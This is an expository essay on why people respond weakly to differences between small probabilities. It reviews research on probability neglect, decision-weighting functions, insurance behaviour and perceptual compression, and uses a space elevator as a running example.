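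People's payments depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was. In an earlier experiment, Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002, *Low-probability insurance decisions*) similarly found that people's degree of concern explained who ignored the risk and who paid far too much, but their probability judgements did not.

For *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction* (2000), Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts about a range of risks. Differences in how much people wanted action came largely from differences in worry, and worry depended heavily on how probable people thought the harm was. Comparing the effects of worry and probability may therefore underestimate the effect of probability, because part of that effect occurs through worry.

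This doesn't explain away the thousandfold result, because payments would have gone up if a larger probability had made participants more worried and worry had made them pay more. The questionnaire respondents also formed their own opinions about hazards, while the insurance experimenters set the probability. Someone's own belief that a danger is likely can worry them even if a change in a researcher's figure doesn't.

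### Thousand, million, billion

People may also miss how much two small probabilities differ because they misjudge the ratio between the large numbers in them. "One in a thousand" and "one in a million" differ only in the second number. In 2013, David Landy and his colleagues tested how well adults judge large numbers by asking them to mark the numbers on lines, including one that ran from a thousand to a billion.

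A billion is a thousand times a million, so if that line is a metre long, a million belongs one millimetre from the left end. About half of the participants placed the numbers reasonably well. Nearly all the others put a million about halfway along, where 500 million should be. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* puts the share who did this at about 35%, and notes that the samples were not very large.

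These participants were right to space numbers evenly within each half of the line, but they wrongly made the stretch from a thousand to a million as long as the stretch from a million to a billion. Landy's group called this a segmented linear heuristic.

A different theory, that the scale is logarithmic, would also put a million in the middle. Equal distances on such a scale stand for equal ratios, and a million is a thousand times a thousand just as a billion is a thousand times a million. The two theories put other numbers in different places, as the table shows for a line one metre long.

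| Number | Correct position | Position with the shortcut | Position on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5 mm | 25 cm | 45 cm |
| 1 million | 1 mm | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| 10 million | 1 cm | 50.5 cm | 67 cm |
| 500 million | 50 cm | 75 cm | 95 cm |

Someone who uses the shortcut puts 1 million and 10 million half a centimetre apart, although the gap is clear to someone who thinks logarithmically. If the same habit carries over to probabilities, one in a million and one in ten million would seem nearly identical because both contain the word "million", and one in a thousand and one in a million would seem a single step apart.

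That is an inference, because these participants placed whole numbers, not probabilities. It also can't be the whole explanation, since about half of the participants placed the numbers well, and flat payments are more common than the shortcut would produce. A good sense of the number line might not help. On a metre-long line from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), one in a thousand belongs one millimetre from the left end, and one in a million belongs a thousandth of a millimetre from it. A person who pictures that line correctly will see both chances as practically zero, because the line shows their difference and not their ratio.

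Training seems to help people judge large magnitudes. *Dealing with Big Numbers* tested an exercise called hierarchical alignment, which connects familiar magnitudes to much larger ones in stages. It made people's estimates of very large times and distances more accurate, and what they learned about one carried over to the other. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from a lack of practice with such scales.

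### Unable to tell, or not using the difference?

A large difference between small chances can go unnoticed in two ways. People may not know that one in a thousand is much more likely than one in a million, or they may know it and still give the same answer for both. The experiments provide much more evidence about one of these failures than the other.

Each participant in the chemical plant experiment saw only one probability. The experiment shows that a single probability, without context, gave people too little information to affect what they would pay, but it can't show that anyone confused two probabilities. Sunstein points out that most educated people would know that a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worse than one of 1 in 1 million. Outside the laboratory, too, people often see only one probability. A reader of a news story about space elevators normally sees one vague statement about the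 chances, not two precise ones to compare.

People also have some sense of how common real dangers are, even without numbers in front of them. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to judge how often various causes kill. The judgements were highly consistent, but participants overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, so the gap between rare and common causes of death seemed smaller than it was. Participants couldn't correct for the sources of this bias, such as how memorable a cause of death was, even when the researchers told them to.

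The number line studies provide the most direct evidence that some people misjudge the sizes of small probabilities. The side-by-side surveys are less clear. A person who would pay 20% more for three times the protection probably understood the ratio but didn't know how it should affect the price. They may instead have missed that 12 in 100,000 is three times 4 in 100,000, but this seems less likely because the arithmetic is easy. Most people have never had to put a price on a risk, so they may pick a reasonable amount for "more safety" and adjust it slightly.

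Other studies show that many people don't look at the probability. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on risky managerial decisions in which participants could ask for more information before choosing. Only 22% asked about probabilities. The experimenters gave another group exact probabilities, and fewer than 20% of that group used the word "probability" while explaining their thinking aloud. People can consider a probability without using the word, so the second figure probably exaggerates the neglect. The first figure is stronger evidence, because people who never ask for a probability can't use it. In another study that Sunstein cites, people deciding whether to buy a product warranty did not mention the chance of needing a repair as a reason.

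Adding one question to these experiments would help to show whether people misjudge the gap between two small probabilities or understand it but don't use it. After people have said what they would pay for protection against a one-in-a-thousand loss and a one-in-a-million loss, the researcher could ask how many times as likely the first is. Someone who offered the same amount for both and answers "a thousand times" understands the numbers but isn't using them. If they answer "ten times", they have misjudged the gap, and a better explanation of the scale might change their offer.

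The space agency official offers a space elevator the same grant whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. If the official saw the two figures a month apart, the plant experiment leads us to expect equal grants. If the official compares them directly, knows the ratio and still awards equal grants, the problem is in turning a probability into an amount of money.

Markets may correct some of this insensitivity even if nobody gets better at judging small probabilities. Sunstein notes that car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious harm in an accident. He compares this with shopping, where most customers couldn't say whether the right price for an item is 20% higher or lower than the label price, yet the cheaper product sells more. A few attentive buyers can change the price for everyone. He found no clear data on whether wages differ between jobs with risks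 as close as 4 and 7 in 100,000. It is also unclear how far the comparison extends to proposals that nobody buys or sells, such as a space elevator, where a few officials and donors may decide how much to spend.

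## Probability neglect: when the outcome crowds out the odds

The space agency official who awards equal grants at one in a thousand and one in a million may be calm, but Sunstein, a legal scholar, is mainly concerned with people who are not. His 2002 essay *Probability Neglect* named their habit of focusing on the outcome and overlooking the odds. For instance, after an air crash that might have been terrorism, some people stop flying even though they accept that the risk is tiny.

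Sunstein agrees that large differences in probability often affect what people do, but he expects the effect to be much weaker when emotions are strong. People also pay more attention to probability when they notice what they lose by ignoring it, and he cites a study in which frequent flyers would give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce a small risk of disaster. Sunstein sometimes uses "probability neglect" for cases without emotion too, but those are better called magnitude insensitivity.

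### Errors that look like neglect

Someone who refuses to fly after a crash may believe that crashes are common. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Learning the true rate should reassure someone who overestimates the risk this way, but a person who neglects probability may already know the rate and be just as frightened.

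Sunstein admits that overestimating a probability and neglecting it are hard to separate in practice, because a vivid image can cause both. He suggests that neglect is the better explanation when people have received the figures and ignored them. One possible case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an abandoned dump for hazardous waste. According to *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009), the local health department published controlled studies that found little evidence of harm, but residents stayed just as worried. Distrust of the department could also explain why they didn't change their minds. Experiments largely avoid this problem because the researcher sets the probability.

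Ignoring base rates is a different mistake from probability neglect. A base rate is how common something is before you consider the evidence about a particular case. Suppose one in a thousand new materials reaches mass production, and the press writes excitedly about all of those and 5% of the rest. A material with excited coverage then has about a 2% chance of reaching mass production. A reader who puts the chance at 90% has ignored the base rate and made a bad estimate. Someone who neglects probability makes little use of any estimate, good or bad.

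### The kiss, the cash and the shock

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reports the best-known experiments on emotion and probability. In one, people chose between a kiss from a favourite film star and a sum of cash. They preferred the cash when they were certain to receive their choice, but the kiss when the chance of receiving their choice was low.

This reversal conflicts with expected utility theory. Under the theory, people choose by comparing *p* × *u*(kiss) with *p* × *u*(cash), where *p* is the chance of winning and *u* is how much they value each prize. Since *p* is the same on both sides, it can't affect which is larger. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weight people give to a probability depends on how much emotion the outcome arouses.

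In another experiment, participants imagined a study that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other participants faced a chance of losing 20 dollars instead. The researchers chose that amount to match what people in a pilot study would pay to avoid the shock.

| Chance | Median payment to avoid the shock | Median payment to avoid losing 20 dollars |
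|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 dollars | 1 dollar |
| 99% | 10 dollars | 18 dollars |

When the probability became 99 times as large, payments to avoid losing money rose 18-fold, but payments to avoid the shock rose by less than half. On the sensitivity scale from the previous section, where 1 means payments rise in proportion to the probability, the money loss scores about 0.63 and the shock about 0.08.

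Participants paid some attention to probability. Raising the chance of a shock from 1% to 99% added only 3 dollars to the median payment, but raising it from 99% to 100% added nearly 10, bringing the median to 19.86 dollars. They seem to have distinguished mainly between a shock that might happen and one that definitely would.

Part of this could be sensible, because the payment also spares people the unpleasant wait, and dread may not depend much on the odds. Sunstein cites experiments in which people waited through a countdown to a possible shock. Their bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but not when they expected a more likely one. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) similarly argues that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it. But dread can explain only the high payment at 1%. Someone who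 would pay about 20 dollars to avoid a certain shock, dread included, should pay nearly as much at 99%, but the median participant offered half that.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein later asked a Harvard law class how much they would have to be paid to accept a shock, using a procedure that gave students a reason to answer honestly. For a shock right after class, the median demand was 50 dollars whether the chance was 1% or 100%. For a shock a year later, it was 50 dollars at 1% and 100 dollars at 100%. The average demands roughly doubled between 1% and 100%, and were much larger than the medians because a few students asked for huge sums. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups had only 12 to 23 students each. The study had no cash penalty for comparison, so it can't show that emotion caused the flat response.

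FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the kiss experiment, by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018, and records it as a failure. The project found a small effect in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 0.87. At that ratio, if half of a group chose the emotional prize when it was certain, about 47% would choose it when it was uncertain. The estimate is precise enough to imply that several thousand people took part, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The replication didn't test the payments to avoid a shock, which are the main evidence for neglect driven by fear.

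### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein's own experiment used smaller probabilities and a realistic decision. The US government was then debating how much arsenic to allow in drinking water, and he asked 83 University of Chicago law students how much they would pay at most to eliminate a cancer risk from the arsenic. The risk was 1 in 1 million for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. Half of the groups also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and that it ate away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the experiment with 67 students at Harvard in 2008.

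| Class | Description | Average payment at 1 in 1 million (median) | Average payment at 1 in 100,000 (median) | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Plain | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) | 2.7 |
| Chicago | Vivid | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) | 1.8 |
| Harvard | Plain | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) | 4.1 |
| Harvard | Vivid | $212 ($200) | $250 ($100) | 1.2 |

A risk ten times as large should have brought payments roughly ten times as large, but no group came close. In both classes, the vivid description made payments even less sensitive to the size of the risk, as Sunstein had predicted. Its main effect was at the lower risk, where it nearly doubled the average payment in Chicago and more than tripled it at Harvard. If the cancer is always fatal, the Harvard students who read the vivid description offered about $212 million per expected death prevented at a risk of 1 in 1 million, but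 only $25 million at 1 in 100,000.

The evidence that emotion made the difference is weaker than it looks in the table. In Chicago, the gap between the plain and vivid ratios was not statistically significant. At Harvard, the higher risk raised payments significantly under the plain description but not under the vivid one. But only 28 students read the vivid version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase.

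The answer format may also have exaggerated the effect. Students picked from a list of amounts that ended at "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 at the lower risk could not specify $1,000 at the higher one. The vivid description raised payments at the lower risk, which left less room for an increase. This would narrow the gap between payments at the two risks even if students fully considered the odds.

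Neither experiment compares one in a thousand with one in a million. The shock experiment compares 1% with 99%, and the arsenic study covers only a tenfold range. If each tenfold step had the same effect, the ratio over three steps would be the cube of the ratio in the table's last column. The Harvard students would then pay about 68 times as much at one in a thousand as at one in a million under the plain description, but only 1.6 times as much under the vivid one. For the Chicago students, the ratios would be 20 and 6. Nobody knows whether the pattern would hold over that range, and the two classes' results differ widely even for the vivid description.

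Sunstein describes a study of outrage in which Peter Sandman and colleagues compared nuclear waste, which tends to make people angry because others impose the risk, with radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People responded in the same way to nuclear waste risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million. At equal risk, they felt more threatened by the waste than by the radon, and the effect was nearly as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Even after the researchers compared the risks with normal levels, outrage had almost as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference. People did respond to a 4,000-fold difference, but only about as much as they responded to outrage. The study measured ratings of threat and intentions to act, not payments.

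### Do people simply care about other things?

The psychologist Paul Slovic disputes that the public is making an error. In his view, experts count expected deaths, while ordinary people also care about whether a risk is voluntary, controllable, fairly shared or especially dreaded. He calls this a "rival rationality" that experts should respect. Someone could reasonably pay more to remove a risk caused by nuclear waste than an equal risk caused by radon, because a company imposed the nuclear waste risk, while radon occurs naturally.

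Sunstein accepts that people have such concerns and that governments should take some of them into account. But he doubts that these concerns explain most disagreements between experts and the public, such as those over shark attacks or nuclear power, where he thinks probability neglect plays a large part.

Slovic's argument explains the size of the payments better than their flatness. If a painful cancer is twice as bad as an ordinary one, people should pay about twice as much to avoid it at either probability, so the ratio between their payments at the two probabilities should be the same for both cancers. At Harvard the ratio fell from 4.1 to 1.2. The argument can explain a flat response if people are paying for something that doesn't depend on the odds. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that people exposed to nuclear waste may want compensation for the insult of having the risk imposed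 on them, and the insult is much the same at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million.

Other values can't explain every result. In a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause. The broader policy also covers terrorism, so it is worth at least as much to anyone, however much they dread an attack. The word "terrorism" probably brought a frightening picture to mind that "all causes" did not.

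### Ignoring the odds or giving them less weight

Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that emotion flattens decision weights (the influence that stated probabilities have on a choice), so that a change in the odds matters less but still matters. Sunstein's word "neglect" suggests that people ignore probabilities, and a group of researchers in Germany and Switzerland has tried to find out which description is better.

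In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked students how much they would pay to avoid various side effects of a drug. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different side effects, and between pairs of gambles in which their own prices replaced the side effects. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, an expected loss of 3 francs, and the other has a 10% chance of causing insomnia, an expected loss of 2.50 francs. A student who weighs the odds picks the insomnia drug, while one who looks only at the worst outcome, a rule decision theorists call minimax, picks the fever drug because fever is less bad.

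In an experiment with 96 students, expected value best described the choices of 73% when the losses were money, but only 20% when the losses were side effects. The share best described by minimax rose from 21% to 76%. The researchers also hid the information behind boxes on a screen and counted how often students opened them. With money, students opened the probability boxes and the outcome boxes about 5.5 times each per choice. With side effects, they opened the outcome boxes 4.5 times and the probability boxes 4.0 times. People who opened the probability boxes four times in one choice were not literally ignoring the odds, although they may have given them little weight afterwards.

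This test also compared minimax with a weak competitor, expected value, which doesn't allow for flatter weights. When Pachur and colleagues compared minimax with prospect theory, which does allow for them, neither was clearly better for the side effects. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, therefore collected more choices from each of 82 students, with chances as low as 0.3%, and fitted the models to each person separately. For money, prospect theory described over 90% of students best. For side effects shown without prices, prospect theory described 29% best, minimax described 31% best, and neither described the other 40%.

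Strict neglect, under which one in a thousand would count the same as one in a million, therefore describes a minority of people, even when the outcomes are unpleasant side effects. But weights that vary less with probability can still lead to similar mistakes when probabilities are small. If the average curves that Suter and colleagues fitted also held far below 0.3%, one in a thousand would count about 28 times as much as one in a million for money, and about seven times as much for side effects.

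Something other than emotion may cause the gap. The psychologists Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued that people can easily multiply 20 dollars by 1%, but can't do the same with a shock or a kiss. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing half of their students the price they had put on each side effect next to its name, which made no detectable difference to their choices. In the same data, people were less sensitive to probability when a loss of money upset them more. This supports the emotional explanation, but the upsetting losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so size alone could explain the result.

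### When the outcome is wonderful

Sunstein's essay is mainly about fear, but he thinks hope works the same way. He quotes a department store manager who bought a lottery ticket at odds of 1 in 76 million and told a reporter, "It's just a number. I'll win." The manager knew the odds, so ignorance doesn't explain the purchase. But Sunstein points out that people also enjoy looking forward to a win, which gives even someone who expects to lose a reason to buy a cheap ticket.

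The experimental support is thinner for hope than for fear. The kiss experiment was the most direct test, and a large replication failed to reproduce its result. Pachur and colleagues ran a smaller test in which 80 students imagined entering raffles for holiday extras, such as a sea view or a massage. With cash prizes, 4% of the students chose as if they were picking the best prize whatever its odds. With the holiday extras, 39% did, while the choices of 59% still fitted expected value. Side effects had flattened decision weights, but the researchers found no sign that the extras did.

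Holiday extras are also mild pleasures. On a ten-point happiness scale, students gave a seaside hotel 8.6 and the same value in cash 7.6. Cheap travel to orbit might produce much stronger feelings, which could make neglect more likely, but none of these studies offered anything comparable or used chances near one in a million.

An enthusiast for space elevators may also be making a different mistake, overestimating the odds because the idea is attractive. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) explains that people who learn that a technology has greater benefits tend to judge its risks as lower because they feel better about it. Asking the enthusiast for a probability would help to tell the two mistakes apart. An enthusiast who answers "about one in three" has let the attraction of the idea raise the estimate, while one who answers "one in a million" and still wants to spend as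 much as at one in a thousand is neglecting the odds.

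## Why small chances are both ignored and overweighted

An enthusiast who would spend as much on a space elevator with a one-in-a-million chance of working as on one with a one-in-a-thousand chance gives the smaller chance too much weight. Other people treat one in a million as zero. Strong emotion and the lack of a comparison can both make people respond similarly to very different chances. Neither easily explains why people err in opposite directions when they face the same small chance, know its exact size and have only a few dollars at stake.

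### Insurance against rare losses

In laboratory insurance auctions, some people ignore a small chance of loss and others overweight it. In one auction, people bid real money to insure against losing 4 dollars, with the chance of the loss ranging from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

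Few people would think hard about 4 cents, so the experimenters kept the chance at 1% and raised the loss to 40 dollars. The bids split in the same way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds. With a 1% chance of loss per round, the probability of no loss in 50 rounds is about 60%, so many bidders may have learned very little from experience.

The average offer hides this split, as it did in the experiment by Schade and colleagues. If half the bidders offer nothing and half offer 2 dollars for insurance worth 40 cents, the average offer is 1 dollar. This suggests that people overvalue the insurance, although half of them ignore the loss.

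The usual view is that people mostly err by ignoring rare losses. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Expected utility theory predicts the reverse. A 10% chance of losing 6 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 60 dollars both have an expected loss of 60 cents, so an insurer could charge the same premium for each. Anyone who dislikes risk should then be more willing to insure against losing 60 dollars.

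Other economists doubted the 1977 result because the participants had nothing to lose. They repeated the original questions and again found that people insured less often as the loss became rarer. They then ran an experiment in which participants earned 60 dollars in a quiz and could lose some or all of it. Each person made 18 decisions about insurance, and a random draw decided which one counted. The chance of a loss varied, while the expected loss and the insurer's mark-up stayed the same. This time people bought more insurance against the rarer, larger losses. The low probability of a disaster alone therefore can't explain why so many households go without flood or earthquake cover.

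The experimenters told participants the odds, but a household has to find them out. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, argue that the time and effort this takes can put people off buying insurance even at a good price. A family that expects to save only a few dollars a year by studying its flood risk may sensibly never start. But this can't explain why people in the auctions bid nothing after the experimenters told them the chance was 1%.

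Many people handle rare losses reasonably well when they know the odds. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* describes an online experiment in which participants knew the chance of a hurricane and the damage it would cause. The choices of 63% of participants were consistent with expected utility theory, although some of these people may have used simpler rules.

### Decision weights

The best-known explanation of overweighting is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they own now. They then multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. A formula called the weighting function turns probabilities into decision weights.

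Overweighting a chance is different from overestimating it. Barberis stresses in *The Psychology of Tail Events* that someone may know a probability exactly and still give the outcome more influence than that probability warrants. He notes that people typically prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, but would rather pay $5 than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000. The expected gain or loss is $5 in each case, so a general liking or dislike of risk can't easily explain both choices. Both make sense if people give a one-in-a-thousand chance a decision weight well above 0.001.

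Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured decision weights by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and certain amounts. The median student valued a 1% chance of winning 200 dollars at 10 dollars, five times its expected value, and a 99% chance at 188 dollars, slightly less than its expected value of 198. Larger sums didn't remove the effect in a Beijing experiment that Tversky and Kahneman cite. Students there could earn about three times their normal monthly income, and still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value on average.

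Tversky and Kahneman summarised their results with this function:

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values of γ raise the weights of small probabilities and reduce those of large ones. The median γ among the students was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. When *p* is very small, the denominator is almost 1, so the weight for a gain is roughly *p*^0.61 and falls only about fourfold each time the probability falls tenfold.

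Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed a different formula. He began with a person who prefers a certain 100,000 dollars to a coin toss for 300,000, but would rather have a one-in-a-million chance of 300,000 dollars than a two-in-a-million chance of 100,000. The smaller prize is twice as likely in both pairs, so under expected utility theory the person should make the same choice each time. Prelec thought the switch was common sense, because the difference between one and two chances in a million feels negligible. His formula reproduces this feeling:

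w(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^α)

ln is the natural logarithm, and α works much like γ. The table compares the two functions for gains, using Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61 and the α of 0.65 from Prelec's illustrations.

| Probability | Weight, Tversky and Kahneman | Weight, Prelec |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00089 | 0.0075 |
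| 1 in 1 million | 0.00022 | 0.0040 |

A chance of one in a thousand is 1,000 times as large as one in a million, but it gets only about 66 times the weight under Tversky and Kahneman's function and about seven times under Prelec's. If a space agency followed Prelec's function and set its grants in proportion to the weights, it would offer a space elevator with a one-in-a-million chance of working about a seventh of what it would offer one with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

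Neither function is evidence about how people treat a chance of one in a million. Tversky and Kahneman's students saw no chance below 1%, and the researchers called their formula a reasonably good approximation only between 5% and 95%. Prelec found that his formula was close to curves other researchers had estimated from similar experiments, but he didn't fit it to new data. The two functions nearly agree at one in a hundred, but at one in a million Prelec's weight is 18 times as large as Tversky and Kahneman's.

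Prelec's figure at one in a million depends on an assumption he called compound invariance. Suppose someone is indifferent between 10,000 dollars for certain and a coin toss for 30,000, and also between a coin toss for 10,000 and a one-in-six chance of 30,000. Prelec assumes that this pattern holds if the person has to win twice in a row. The coin toss then becomes a 1 in 4 chance, the one-in-six chance becomes 1 in 36, and some smaller prize replaces the 10,000 dollars.

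With an α of 0.65, this assumption means that cubing a probability roughly squares its weight. For example, the cube of 1 in 100 is one in a million, and the square of 0.067, the weight of 1 in 100, is 0.0045, close to the 0.0040 in the table. The weight at one in a million is therefore extrapolated from much larger chances. It could easily be wrong, because people may not think about a one-in-a-million chance the way they think about winning several coin tosses in a row.

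### Rounding to zero

Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that the weighting function behaves badly close to zero. They reasoned that people have a limited ability to grasp extreme probabilities, so they either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. In 1992 they repeated that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether."

In the 1979 theory, people also simplify their options before weighing them, for example by rounding the numbers and dropping outcomes that seem too unlikely to matter. This matches the split in the auctions, because someone who drops a 1% chance of loss bids nothing for insurance, while someone who keeps it gives it too much weight and bids too much.

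The smooth weighting formulas have no step at which people dismiss a tiny chance. According to *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009), the standard functions imply that people will insure fully against any loss that is rare enough, even at an unfair price, because the weight shrinks more slowly than the probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's γ for losses, the weight is about eight times the probability at one in a thousand and about 72 times at one in a million. The functions therefore predict that people will accept prices further above the fair price as disasters get rarer, yet many people refuse to pay anything.

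The 1977 paper on insurance suggested that people refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold. Someone whose threshold lay between one in a thousand and one in a million would treat those two chances very differently, but one in a million and one in a billion alike. Nobody has a general formula for where the threshold lies. If the people who bid nothing in the auctions were using a threshold, it was above 1%, while people who buy lottery tickets give weight to chances of 1 in 292 million.

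People's choices between gambles are also a poor guide to how they will insure. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people, including how they weighted probabilities. Seventeen common models of choice based on these measurements predicted insurance decisions poorly. Weighting functions may describe the average gambler fairly well but leave out whatever makes a person notice or dismiss a particular danger.

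### Compressed odds

Weighting functions describe people's choices without explaining them. One possible cause is that people perceive probabilities on a compressed scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. The psychologists Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney proposed in 2012 that people's sense of probability follows a straight line in log odds. *Dissecting Bayes* gives their formula:

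log odds of perceived chance = γ × (log odds of true chance) + (1 − γ) × (log odds of *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the one probability that a person perceives correctly, and γ sets how strongly other probabilities are compressed. If *p*₀ is one in three and γ is 0.6, one in a thousand feels like about 1 in 84, and one in a million feels like about 1 in 5,300. Both seem much likelier than they are, and the ratio between them shrinks from 1,000 to about 62. For tiny chances the odds and the probability are almost equal, so γ has the same meaning as the sensitivity measure for insurance payments, and a ratio of 1,000 becomes about 1,000^γ.

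This distortion appears even when people aren't making a risky choice. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched a series of visual displays and reported the relative frequency in the last one. Most of them overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, although a few did the opposite. Attitudes toward risk can't explain these errors, because the participants were only reporting what they had seen.

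Compression may be a side effect of how the brain copes with very wide ranges. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* notes that brightness varies by a factor of a billion between starlight and strong daylight, and that the frequencies of different causes of death vary by a factor of a million. Nerve cells can signal only a limited range, so the visual system adjusts to its surroundings, and a lit sign that dazzles at night looks dim by day. As a result, the same ratio can seem large in one setting and small in another. If people adjust to probabilities in a similar way, someone used to chances between 5% and 95% would have little of that range left for telling one in a thousand from one in a million.

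Compression explains why people overweight small chances and why those chances feel alike, but not why people ignore them, as if they were zero. Zero is infinitely far away on a log-odds scale, and the formula moves every tiny chance away from it.

### A pull towards the middle

People may also give similar answers because they aren't sure what the right answer is. In experiments on gambles, beliefs and economic forecasts, Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured how unsure people were that their decision was the best one. When people were unsure, or when the researchers made the problem complicated, their answers varied much less with the probabilities and moved towards an intermediate option.

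In *Cognitive uncertainty*, a column for general readers, Enke and Graeber give an example from April 2011, when intelligence officers told Barack Obama that the chance of finding Osama bin Laden in a compound in Pakistan was between 30% and 95%. Obama replied that it was 50:50, which in effect meant "I don't know".

Even a slight pull toward a default answer could hide the difference between two tiny chances. Suppose someone's answer is an average that gives 99% of the weight to the stated probability and 1% to a default of 50%. A stated chance of one in a thousand becomes about 0.6%, and one in a million becomes about 0.5%. The first chance was 1,000 times the second, but the first answer is only about 20% larger.

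If the mind averages in log odds, the effect is smaller and the result is Zhang and Maloney's formula, in which *p*₀ is the person's default and γ falls as the person becomes less certain. Compression and uncertainty may therefore be two descriptions of one process. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) also looks for the source of the weighting function in how people represent probabilities. In Bayesian explanations of this kind, people combine a vague impression of a number with what they expect such numbers to be, and rely more on the expectation when the impression is vaguer.

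*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) instead attributes the apparent weighting to the difficulty of comparing a gamble with a list of certain payments. People who find the comparison hard give answers nearer the middle of the list, which is too high for a small chance and too low for a large one. Under this model, people can seem to underweight small chances when asked for a probability instead of a price. The model also implies that answers become accurate as the chance approaches zero, because a gamble that almost never pays is easy to compare with money. If so, people should overvalue a one-in-a-million ticket much less than either weighting function implies.

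### Described and experienced chances

In most of these experiments, researchers told people the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often learn the odds from experience. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues studied this in 2004 by letting participants sample from two gambles as often as they liked before choosing one. These participants chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, whereas people who read a description of a gamble usually give rare outcomes too much weight.

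Barberis explains that some participants never saw the rare outcome in the small samples they took. In 100 draws, an outcome with a chance of one in a thousand has about a 90% chance of never appearing, and one with a chance of one in a million has a 99.99% chance. Most people would see 100 ordinary results in either case and have no reason to treat the two gambles differently. The few who did see the rare outcome would have seen it in 1% of their draws. They might conclude that the one-in-a-thousand outcome was ten times as likely as it is, or that the one-in-a-million outcome was 10,000 times as likely.

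Limited samples can therefore lead most people to neglect a small chance and a few to overestimate it. But Barberis notes that sampling error explains only part of Hertwig's result. Experience can also lead people to overweight rare events. One explanation for the high past returns on shares is that investors give too much weight to the few crashes they have lived through, and so demand a reward for the risk of another.

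### A technology that nobody has built

People have to judge the odds of a space elevator for themselves before a decision weight can apply. If an official thinks the chance is one in a million, Tversky and Kahneman's function gives it a decision weight of roughly 1 in 4,600, and Prelec's gives it 1 in 250. An official who thinks the chance is one in a thousand gives it more weight, but much less than 1,000 times as much.

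The weight people give a probability may also depend on what the uncertainty is about. Tversky and Kahneman cite research in which people preferred betting on uncertain events in their own field of expertise to betting on matched games of chance. A materials engineer might therefore bet more on a space elevator than on a lottery ticket with the same prize, even if they believed the odds were equal.

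If compressed perception is the main cause, people who try to picture the chances should report figures that are too high and too close together, but never zero. If uncertainty is the main cause, the figures should be higher still. Few members of the public know much about cable materials, so many should answer near their default, perhaps 50:50, and their estimates would mostly reflect their lack of knowledge. Engineers who had studied the cable should rely less on that default and change their estimates more when they learn that a material has become stronger.

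Someone who judges from experience, however, will probably treat the chance as zero, because no space elevator has been built in the 130 years since Tsiolkovsky's proposal. But even if the chance were one in a thousand each year, there would be about an 88% chance of going 130 years without one.

People can also draw on their experience of other inventions. They are likely to remember aircraft and the Moon landings more easily than the many proposals that failed, which would make their estimates too high. Readers who know the elevator only from enthusiastic articles are more like the people who read descriptions of gambles, and may give too much weight to the small chance that it will be built.

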